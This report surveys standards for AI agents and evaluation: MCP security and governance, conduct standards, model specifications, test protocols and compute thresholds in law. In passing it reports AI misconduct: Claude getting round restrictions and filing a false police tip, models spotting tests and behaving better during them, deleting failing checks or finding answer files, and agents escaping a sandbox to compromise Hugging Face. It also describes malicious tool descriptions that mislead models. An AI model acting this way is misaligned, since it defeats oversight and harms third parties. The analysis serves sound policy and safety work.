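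Zhou and colleagues examined how safely automatic registration works in practice and found a flaw in it on 96.6 percent of the servers they tested, a result that Bucknall and colleagues repeat. That percentage covers only 119 of the 7,973 live servers. Of the live servers, 3,233 (41 percent) required no authentication, 2,312 used a fixed key, and 2,428 used OAuth. Of those using OAuth, 1,118 advertised automatic registration. The researchers then excluded duplicates, servers that did not work properly, and 316 that companies had placed behind strict access controls.

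All 119 servers tested had at least one flaw, and 115 had a flaw related to registration. Many of the flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account, and the researchers reported those they confirmed to the affected companies. The test only worked on servers with automatic registration, so the result does not apply to servers that register clients some other way. The excluded company servers may well be better protected.

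The 41 percent with no authentication could be the larger problem. Most of those that Zhou and colleagues examined looked like tests or demonstrations with nothing to protect, but one was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could retrieve more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

Bucknall and colleagues claim only that the conditions exist for MCP to develop a security deficit like the internet's, not that it already has one. They also point out that some weaknesses lie in the AI models rather than the protocol. A malicious server can supply a tool description that misleads the model, much as a phishing email misleads a person. No change to MCP's messages would remove this weakness. It could shrink or grow quickly, though, because developers replace models every few months, while people's susceptibility to fraud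 changes little over the years.

The proposed remedies follow the history of HTTPS: free tools that scan and certify servers, libraries that warn users by default about uncertified servers, and large buyers or government agencies that insist on certification. Someone would first have to define the security features to certify, and the specification does not yet define many important ones.

### Who decides, and whether it helps

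In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI, Google and other companies under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Eight companies, the most the charter allows, hold the top tier of membership: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Members in the next tier share one board seat, and smaller members have none. For the first three years Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the founding projects, can each veto changes to the charter.

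Within the foundation, MCP's two lead maintainers have the final say for life, and only they can propose changes to how the project runs. Contributors cannot remove them. Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with the IETF, where a committee of ten randomly drawn participants appoints the leaders, and twenty eligible participants can start proceedings to remove one. They acknowledge that the IETF is less open than its rules suggest, since companies pay many of the people who take part. Other Linux Foundation projects also give contributors more power than MCP does. In PyTorch, a widely used AI library, the core maintainers can vote out the lead maintainer.

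They do not accuse anyone of abusing this power, but they worry that the leaders could favour their employers' products or leave out a security measure that their employers dislike. MCP's code is open, so unhappy developers can copy it and start a rival. This is a weak safeguard, because many of the companies that might back a rival already support MCP through the foundation.

Bucknall and colleagues themselves raise a better reply, that concentrated control may be good for security because a few people can give it priority and act on it. Certificates offer some support for this, since Apple alone imposed the 398-day limit that had twice failed in the forum's votes. MCP's maintainers likewise replaced their recommended registration method after eight months, which a larger, more representative body would have struggled to do.

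In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported that MCP's official libraries, when they start a server on the user's own computer, run whatever command the configuration contains without checking it. One proposed remedy was to start only verified servers. Anthropic declined, replying that MCP assumes the configuration is trustworthy, so whoever builds the host application is responsible for protecting it. That position is defensible, and the remedy would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Still, control over the libraries was as concentrated as control over registration, and it did not produce a fix.

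MCP's maintainers also have no equivalent of a browser maker's power to refuse a bad certificate. They control only a specification, some libraries and an official registry of servers, and they have put off scanning the servers' code until a later version of the registry. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark gained trust over fifteen versions and then began secretly copying users' messages to an outside address. The makers of the main host applications are best placed to act as gatekeepers. If their applications refused to connect to servers that use the deprecated registration method, the method would probably disappear within a year. Otherwise, it will probably stay in use after it is removed from the specification.

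### Who else is writing standards for agents

Most of the foundation's other projects also concern connection. The best known is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google released in April 2025 to let agents from different makers pass work to one another. IBM had released a protocol with a similar purpose a month earlier. A2A joined the foundation in August 2026.

Government bodies have taken a supporting role. Through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST holds meetings and writes voluntary guidelines to inform standards that industry will write. It also works with the developers of open protocols and researches how agents can prove their identity and how to test their security. In its February announcement, NIST asked for comments on agent security and on a paper about identity and authorisation, with deadlines in March and April. During the OSI contest, in 1988, the Commerce Department,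 to which NIST belongs, told agencies to buy a design with few finished products. By contrast, NIST now supports protocols that companies have already deployed, which avoids that mistake but gives it no way to require anything that industry would prefer not to do.

Two IETF groups are working on standards that come closer to conduct, one on how site owners state their preferences about AI and one on how crawlers prove who they are. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency to which the CCITT belonged, has started work on standards for agents, and so has a Chinese government research academy.

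The newest effort is *Interoperable Context* (2026), a statement dated 7 December from OpenAI, Notion, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It commits the four companies to letting customers carry their documents, instructions and reusable skills from one agent to another. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Team Up to Make AI Data Portable* (2026) describes them as developing standards, but the statement contains no specification and no dates. The companies will adopt existing standards, including MCP, and write new ones where none exist. They also say that conversation histories, memories and personalisation may reasonably stay private within one product. Users would probably miss these most when switching, so the companies have offered to share what they lose least by sharing. Anthropic and Google are not signatories.

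### What a valid message can still do

In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its AI model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's article that month, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, describes one case. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small version of the model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic described the overall impact of the unintended actions as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

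A connection standard would not have prevented the false tip. A web form accepts any submission with the right fields filled in, and if the police had offered an MCP server instead, the tip would have been a valid call. MCP's principle of user consent depends on a person reviewing what the agent is about to do, and automated tests often run without one. A rule that the model should stop when it meets a restriction would have helped, as would a way for the police to see that the visitor was an agent and whom to call about it.

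### A thin layer for conduct

Short conduct standards could supply the second of these without settling how agents should behave in general. The main candidates are agent identity, delegated authority, action logs and incident reports. They differ in who pays and who benefits, so the earlier evidence predicts a different result for each.

Under the July 2026 version of MCP, clients should name themselves in every request, but a client can give any name it likes. Proving identity requires a cryptographic signature, which the IETF's group on crawlers is working on. Well-known companies gain from signing if websites treat identified agents better, while operators of misbehaving agents gain from staying anonymous. Email authentication had similar incentives, and senders had the full set of tools for nearly a decade before Google and Yahoo made them compulsory. Signatures for agents will probably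 spread among well-known companies first and become general only if large sites, or firms such as Cloudflare that handle traffic for many sites, refuse unsigned agents. This prediction would be wrong if unsigned agents became rare at sites that don't refuse them.

Identity can also mean the person behind the agent, which is much harder to agree on. Investigators would like to know who sent an agent, but users have good reasons not to tell every website they visit. ICANN took more than seven years to partly settle the same conflict over WHOIS records. Even naming only the company has a drawback, since a shop could use the name to block a competitor's agents.

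Delegated authority is a record of what the user has allowed an agent to do, such as reading a calendar without deleting from it, or spending up to $200. OAuth tokens can already carry such limits. The service that holds the account can refuse requests without a valid token, and it has reason to, because its own customers suffer otherwise. This candidate is the most like a connection standard and should spread furthest without a law, starting with payments and business accounts. Long chains of services will be harder, because each step is another place to lose track of what the user agreed to. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 passed the user's authority on to a further service. Repeating their survey in two years would test the prediction. If servers that hold customer data still often require no authentication, self-interest is a weaker protection than the prediction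 assumes.

An action log records each call, its time, the authority behind it and the result. MCP's July 2026 version makes such logs easier to keep because each web request now shows the tool's name in its header, so a company's gateway can record or block the call without opening the message. Companies will want logs for their own repairs and audits, but they may not want to show them to an outsider who has suffered harm, since the logs may prove the company at fault.

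Public logs worked for certificates because browsers came to reject any certificate that lacked a log's timestamp, and because certificates contain no secrets. Agents' logs are full of private messages, so operators could at most publish hashes of them, which would let an investigator check later that nobody had altered the records. Keeping logs will therefore probably become routine, but sharing them will probably stay rare until a law or a large customer requires it. This prediction will be wrong if the main agent companies routinely show their logs to outsiders who have been harmed before then.

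Regulators can meanwhile learn from the tools developers publish. Stein tracked tools for making payments as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. The method can give early warning, since an unofficial calendar tool appeared on GitHub months before Anthropic and OpenAI built one into their products. But it shows only which tools developers install, not what agents did with them.

Of the four, incident reports have the worst incentives. The company that files one risks embarrassment, while most of the lessons go to its competitors, regulators and the public. DigiNotar kept its breach quiet for six weeks. Anthropic's October report shows that a company may publish anyway, but even that report came too late for the police in Philadelphia. A common form would be easy to write, and by Kaplow's reasoning worth writing early, because the same few fields would work for almost every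 incident. Without a duty to file it, probably only a handful of companies will report, and they will decide for themselves what counts as an incident and take their time. This expectation would prove too pessimistic if most large agent companies voluntarily published detailed reports within weeks.

### Written behaviour specifications

None of these four requires an agent to stop when it meets a restriction. Some AI companies cover such questions in long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026 and described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets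 and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

The revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's reason is that more capable models need to use judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. The change moves the document away from detailed rules, whereas Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation move from principles towards rules.

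Kaplow's arithmetic suggests why this may make sense for a model. In the invented example earlier, the rule cost 100 to write and 1 per use. The norm cost 10 to write but 5 per use, because somebody had to interpret it each time. A capable model can interpret the norm almost for free. If the norm also costs 1 per use, it is 90 cheaper than the rule, however often the model applies it.

This leaves out the cost of misjudgement. Suppose the model gets the norm wrong once in 100 uses, each error costs 500, and an exact rule would prevent it. That adds an average of 5 per use, so the rule becomes cheaper after 18 uses. The October incidents were such misjudgements, and they suggest that a few situations, such as running into a restriction, come up often enough to deserve an exact rule even when the rest of the document is general.

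A company can revise its own specification at any time, so these documents should keep up with the technology better than any committee's text. Their weakness is enforcement. OpenAI writes the Model Spec, trains its models on it and judges whether they comply, so it is a gatekeeper only over itself. In this respect the Model Spec resembles certificate authorities' policies before 2011, which each issuer wrote for itself. Outsiders also have little to check in a norm such as "care".

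The natural next step would be a common specification for all developers. Companies compete partly on how their models behave, so Simcoe's findings on commercial conflict predict a slow negotiation. The EU's code of practice suggests that developers would agree on what to document and report, and leave the disputed choices to each company. This prediction fails if competing developers adopt the same text on a disputed point without pressure from a law or a large customer. That is most likely to happen with a rule that an agent must stop and ask when it meets a restriction, because the rule is short and would benefit users of every company's agents.

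## Evaluation protocols: what can be standardised about testing a model

A rule that agents must stop when they meet a restriction is of little use unless someone can test whether they do, and the same is true of most safety promises. If a company reports that its new model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests, an outsider can't judge that figure without knowing which requests the company tried, how many times it tried each one, and who decided what counted as a refusal.

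An evaluation protocol settles such questions. Testers make six sets of choices, and agreed answers go out of date much faster for some than for others. The lifetimes below are rough estimates.

| Part of an evaluation | What testers must decide | How long an agreed answer could last |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which questions or jobs to set | One to two years for the hardest |
| Set-up and tools | Prompts, number of attempts, software the model may use | Months |
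| Tester's access | Which version, with or without safeguards, and which records | Years, if developers accept it |
| Statistics | How to calculate and state uncertainty | Decades |
| Report format | Which facts to publish, and in what layout | Years, with additions |
| Pass mark | What score is good enough | No longer than the tasks behind it |

### One exam, 22 months

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made it to be an exam that leading models would fail, and in January 2025 they did. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a top score of 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

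That is a rise of 66 points in 22 months, or 3 points a month. At the IETF's median pace of 1,170 days, about 38 months, a committee that began writing a standard around the exam in January 2025 would publish it in the spring of 2028. If scores kept rising by 3 points a month, they would reach 100 percent in the summer of 2027. They will probably level off below 100 percent, since exams of this kind usually contain some faulty questions. But an exam stops being useful once the best models all get about the same score, which testers call saturation.

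The two scores are not strictly comparable either. The 2026 model could use tools and the 2025 models could not, so some of the gain may come from the tools rather than the model. The makers have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

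A formal standard would be a poor place to keep test questions, but it could specify how a test's owner should number its versions and when to retire it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends version numbers such as 1.0.0. The first digit changes when the design does, the second when the owner adds or adjusts something, and the third when somebody fixes a bug. The network, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU, wrote the guidance for outside testers.

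### Why two testers get different scores

The number of attempts alone can determine whether a model passes a test. If a model solves a hard problem 30 percent of the time, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. A tester who allows five and counts any success will record a pass 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Testers can defend either method, because one attempt is closer to what an ordinary user sees and five is closer to what a determined attacker could get.

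The network separates how testers mark answers from how they obtain them. Testers should always mark by the same criteria. But if they want to know the most each model can do, they may adjust the prompt and settings for each one, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is.

Testers who adjust the prompt may tune it to the same questions they later report results on. The network therefore suggests trying things out on a handful of questions, tuning on 70 to 80 percent of the set, and keeping the rest for the final score. On a 1,000-question exam, that could leave 200. A score of 68 percent on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, compared with about 3 points on all 1,000, so a rival that scores 4 points higher on the smaller set may just have been lucky. The network adds that testers can tune on a smaller share of a very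 large set.

The formula behind those margins is much older than AI, so statistics is the easiest part of testing to standardise. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose a newer method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. According to a NIST summary, they tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Testers can apply a method like this to old results if they kept the individual answers and not just the average.

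Many open-ended tests now use an AI model as the marker. Changing the marker can change the scores, so a tester who wants comparable scores has to keep using the same model, even after its maker withdraws it. The network advises checking a sample of the model's marks against human judgement.

Even the model itself may differ slightly between hosts, because companies that host a model for others sometimes compress it to save money, which can make it less capable. Like a security certificate, a test result therefore covers only one version run in one way.

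### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. AI models can learn to detect tests and behave better during them without anyone intending it.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83 times in 100.

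That model is now old, and by July 2026 the network was listing test recognition among the common problems testers should expect. Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and testers should report this. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure that.

A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on the result. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10 percent of real jobs, recognises 80 percent of tests, and never takes the shortcut when it recognises a test. Testers will see the shortcut in only 2 percent of tests. A company that allows a rate of up to 3 percent would release the model.

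Standardising the tasks makes this worse, because the more testers use one published set, the more likely it is to end up in training data and look familiar to models. One remedy is to keep the tasks secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data they have never seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text. The article connects the launch to reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

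Models also cheat in ways that don't depend on recognising a test. The network mentions models that searched the web for the answers, deleted the checks that their code was failing, or found solution files that somebody had left accessible. Cutting off the internet prevents the web searches and accidents like the false tip to the Philadelphia police. But a sealed-off computer is less like a real workplace, so a model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. A protocol can't remove this trade-off, but it can require testers to state which side they chose.

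### Guides, software and joint tests

Most existing efforts don't prescribe which tasks to test a model on. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide to tests that software can run and mark. The guide is voluntary and covers setting an objective, choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Testers pick their own benchmark. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that accuracy alone is not enough and that testers should also measure reliability, meaning whether a system performs consistently.

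In August 2026 the agency published a draft that goes further in the same direction. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own tests instead of using one-size-fits-all ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST has also tried to speed up formal standard-setting. In a pilot that began in March 2025, it prepares early "zero drafts" of standards, and testing is one of the first two subjects.

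The international network's guidance built on NIST's first draft and came out about six months after it. That is very quick for a text from ten governments and institutions, and the narrow scope must have helped. The guidance leaves out tests needed to assess the risks of rogue agents and biological weapons: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of whether AI helps people do things they could not do otherwise. It also refers readers elsewhere for most of the special problems of testing agents.

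The UK's AI Security Institute wrote Inspect, a software framework that anyone has been able to use for free since 2024. Inspect divides a test into tasks, a method by which the model attempts them, and a scorer, and it logs each run. Two institutes that use Inspect may choose different tasks, but either can open the other's logs and repeat the test. Inspect comes with many public benchmarks and saves testers from writing their own code, so they benefit from it even if nobody else uses it, a property that Thaler and Aboba recommended designing into protocols.

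The network's institutes have also tested models together. In a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. An exercise in 2025 tested agents. The main aim was to compare methods, not to rank models. Such comparisons need the records the network recommends keeping of the host, the settings and the exact version. Without them, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or from the laboratories.

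None of this requires a developer to give testers access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has written a short standard, AEF-1, on the minimum access, independence and transparency that an outside test needs. The EU's code of practice adds some pressure, because companies that sign its safety chapter promise valid evaluations that others can reproduce. These are open-ended norms, and the developer still decides who can test its model.

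### A label that software can read

*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each AI system carry its test results in a file that software can read. The proposal is based on the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. American government purchasing rules made such lists a common requirement without a treaty.

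The file, called a risk manifest, would name the model, its version and the companies responsible for it, and describe its intended use, data sources, performance and known failures. Other fields would cover bias, energy use, security, human oversight and possible misuse, and a final part would match the system to the laws that apply to it. A short example describes a system that helps hospitals decide which patients are most urgent. It has a "disparate impact ratio" of 0.87, its training emitted 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and nobody has validated it for children.

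A disparate impact ratio compares how often two groups get a favourable decision. If 40 percent of one group and 46 percent of another get an urgent appointment, the ratio is 40/46, or 0.87. The ratio can't be interpreted without the names of the groups, which the short example omits. Under the full proposal, developers would have to give the groups and the definition used. Wasi and colleagues deliberately don't choose between rival definitions of fairness, so two regulators could reach opposite verdicts on the same file, though they would at least be using the same numbers.

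The bigger problem is whether the numbers are true. A digital signature can prove that nobody changed a figure after the developer signed it, but not that the developer ran a fair test. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that independent auditors repeat the tests on the same data, identified by its hash. The invalid codes that so many websites sent under P3P suggest that this concern is justified. But auditors need access to the model to repeat a test, and a file format cannot provide that access.

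Developers might also train a system to do well on the listed measures without making it any safer. Under the proposal, they would have to explain why they chose each measure, and an auditor could withdraw a certificate if the system behaved differently in use. This may work for a hospital tool with thousands of recorded decisions, but it would work much less well for a rare catastrophe, where the first bad result in use is the catastrophe itself. The proposal's compulsory measures cover bias, energy and data, so developers would have to report results on weapons or hacking in the general fields on security and misuse.

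Major versions of the format would come out every few years, with extensions in between. That pace suits a layout but would be far too slow for a list of tests.

### Too early or too late

Critics of early standards think the science is too young. NIST says consistent practices for evaluating AI are only beginning to emerge. A bad method written into a law or a purchasing contract is hard to remove, as the Orange Book showed. The network also warns that automated marking can push testers towards testing whatever software can easily mark. If buyers accept a standard automated test as proof of safety, developers will have less reason to pay for slow and expensive tests by experts.

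Wasi and colleagues reply that a lack of standards doesn't free developers, who still have to satisfy several incompatible sets of requirements. Faveri and colleagues include early standards for definitions and measurement among their lessons from other industries. The confusion in how scores are now reported is also a fair argument for standards. Companies, leaderboards and researchers publish scores in different layouts and often leave out the settings, so a reader can't tell whether a model scored higher because it was better or because it had more attempts.

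The worry that the science is immature is a good reason not to fix tasks, prompts or pass marks yet, but it doesn't justify leaving the report format open. Testers are unlikely to regret recording the model's version and the number of attempts, whatever they later discover about AI. They would also use the format thousands of times before it needed changing, and Kaplow's arithmetic favours an exact rule in that case.

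It is difficult to standardise how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, so a company that wants a clean result has an incentive to run one. But the best techniques change with each generation of models, so a standard that listed them would soon be out of date. A standard could still require testers to disclose their effort, including the prompts they tried, the ones they dropped and the money they spent. Companies could still run poor tests, but other experts would be able to recognise them.

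### The Paris Call

In November 2026 a group of governments and companies discussed model evaluation at a meeting hosted by the French president. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to "the absolute necessity of implementing rigorous evaluation standards". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including France, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) instead counts six countries and ten companies.

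The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and put them in a shared public repository, but they did not choose the format or set a date. The companies' promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let an outsider test its models could sign this without changing its practice. Another passage commits the signatories to independent evaluation and strict compliance with safety standards, but the standards are those that national authorities set or recognise, so the commitment has no effect where an authority has none.

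CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc adds that it sets no shared limits on risk, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, seven weeks before the declaration, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had asked for much more, including mandatory testing of the most advanced models.

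The critics are right about outside testing. The promise to share results could be more useful, because each report in a common format makes the others easier to compare. A company that has already run a test loses little by using that format, but it loses more if the result is embarrassing, and companies will presumably have a large say in which findings count as sensitive.

### What is likely to settle, and when

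Developers will probably standardise report formats, logs and margins of error first, more by sharing software such as Inspect than by adopting formal standards. By the end of 2028, most leading developers will probably be publishing results with the model's version, the settings, the number of attempts and a margin of error, in a format that software can read. If they still publish only percentages then, the ease of reporting tests properly was not enough, and companies need outside pressure even to do that.

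Fixed sets of questions will keep becoming outdated. Testers will probably replace the hardest ones every year or two and keep more of them secret. An exam from 2026 is unlikely to still distinguish between the leading models in 2029. If one did, that would suggest either that somebody had found a much better way to write exams or that progress had slowed sharply.

Developers will probably keep deciding for themselves whether to give outside testers access until a law or a large customer demands it, because they have as little incentive to grant access as to report incidents. It would be strong evidence against this if several rival companies gave the same outside testers full access before each release, under published terms that none of them could waive. Agreement on pass marks is likely to take longest, and governments may well write pass marks into law before there are tests that can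 support them.

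## Capability thresholds: compute limits, company frameworks and proposed replacements

Lawmakers often want extra duties to apply only to the most powerful AI models, but no agreed test yet identifies them. Most of these lawmakers have therefore relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A company can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts. If it has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they will reach 10²⁵ operations after about 12 days and 10²⁶ after about 116. The data centre's owner can do the same calculation, so an inspector can compare the two figures. Tests of dangerous abilities can't be run until a model exists, and two competent testers may disagree about the result. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high compute threshold leaves out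 universities and small firms.

California's lawmakers wrote similar reasons into their law. The California Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider comparable thresholds elsewhere, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

| Rule | Line, in operations | Status in December 2026 | Who can move the line |
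|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Rescinded in January 2025 | Formerly the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | The legislature |
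| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | The legislature |

In the EU, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold is presumed capable of large-scale harm. Its provider must notify the Commission but may argue that the presumption is wrong. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as capable of such harm.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's compute count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Developers above the compute threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. An analysis by a California Assembly committee notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these frameworks. The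 law therefore uses compute to determine who must have a framework, but lets each company decide what level of capability counts as dangerous.

New York's legislature first passed a broader definition. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, it added training-cost tests of about $100 million for large models and $5 million for some smaller ones. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's. Illinois has since passed a law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

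### How a fixed line decays

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, it falls tenfold roughly every 15 months, and matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year later and 2.8 × 10²³ after two years.

EU lawmakers agreed on their threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. Three years later, matching the ability of a model trained at that threshold would take about 4.6 × 10²² operations. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so a developer could now match the models lawmakers had in mind without reaching even that lower threshold. The estimate is an average across many benchmarks, and the compute needed for dangerous skills may not fall at the same rate.

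How much this matters depends on the harm. The ability to help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous in a model trained with less compute, and a fixed compute threshold will miss more of the models with that ability each year. If the worry is instead about abilities nobody has seen before, a law needs to catch only the newest and strongest models. A fixed threshold seemed likely to keep catching those, because companies have kept increasing their compute.

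A disclosure by Anthropic has weakened that assumption. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms. The operation count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

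A Claude model below that line is not a "frontier model" under California's law, even if it led the field when it came out. Anthropic is probably still covered, because a single training run above the line makes a company a frontier developer, and a reply to backslashN points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more compute. But the duty to publish a transparency report before release applies to each frontier model separately. The EU's line is ten times lower, so it probably covers more of these models.

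Supporters of compute thresholds, such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defend them as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. On that view the threshold can be crude, because the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some testing and paperwork. The defence is reasonable for models wrongly included, but it works less well for models wrongly left out, because nobody examines them. Better algorithms increase the number of models wrongly left out.

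Supporters also point out that governments can update the threshold. The Commission can do so without a new law, but has kept it at 10²⁵. California's lawmakers chose a slower method. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition every year by regulation, according to LegiPlex. An early draft of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. According to a California Assembly (2025) analysis, the drafters replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature to address opposition.

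The first recommendations are due by January 2027. If the legislature acts on them that year, a new threshold could take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed the law. By then, the same ability would take about one fifty-sixth of the compute, according to Ho and colleagues' estimate. Lowering the threshold to about 1.8 × 10²⁴ would restore its original reach, but it would also cover less efficient developers whose models are much weaker.

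Tests based on money avoid part of this problem. According to Reason Foundation, a Michigan bill has no compute threshold and applies to companies that spent at least $100 million over the past year, if they put $5 million or more into one model. A company that spends this much stays covered however efficient its algorithms become. Such a test would miss a small firm that copies an existing model cheaply.

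### The incident that fell below the threshold

California's law also has a threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (National Law Review). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the stricter one.

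The case suggests that a law can cover the right company and still not require a report of the event that matters. A lower harm threshold would have produced a report, perhaps along with many trivial ones. While a technology's failures are still unfamiliar, receiving trivial reports seems better than missing important ones.

### What the company frameworks measure

In their own frameworks, companies try to measure danger directly. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the abilities that would create intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. One way to test for such an ability is to have novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps towards a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success.

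The frameworks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2025 all set capability thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic kept that danger under review without a formal threshold. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

The three companies' definitions for weapons are fairly similar, since all of them cover a model that gives serious help to people who lack expertise or resources. But each company decides how much help is serious. If 10 of 100 novices complete the task without a model and 15 of 100 complete it with one, a company could describe the result as a 50% increase or as five more people, and could reasonably judge the help serious or not.

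The definitions for AI research have much less in common:

| Framework | Ability that triggers extra safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress becomes substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The model can do all the work of a junior researcher who works remotely |

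OpenAI defines its threshold by how much a model helps individuals, Google DeepMind by how fast the whole field moves, and Anthropic by whether a model can replace a worker. A model that made every researcher much faster without being able to replace any of them would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. "Below the threshold" therefore means something different at each company.

The companies also differed in what they required once a model crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI required sufficient safeguards before release and, at a higher threshold, during development. Google DeepMind required a safety case before release. Anthropic went furthest by promising to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

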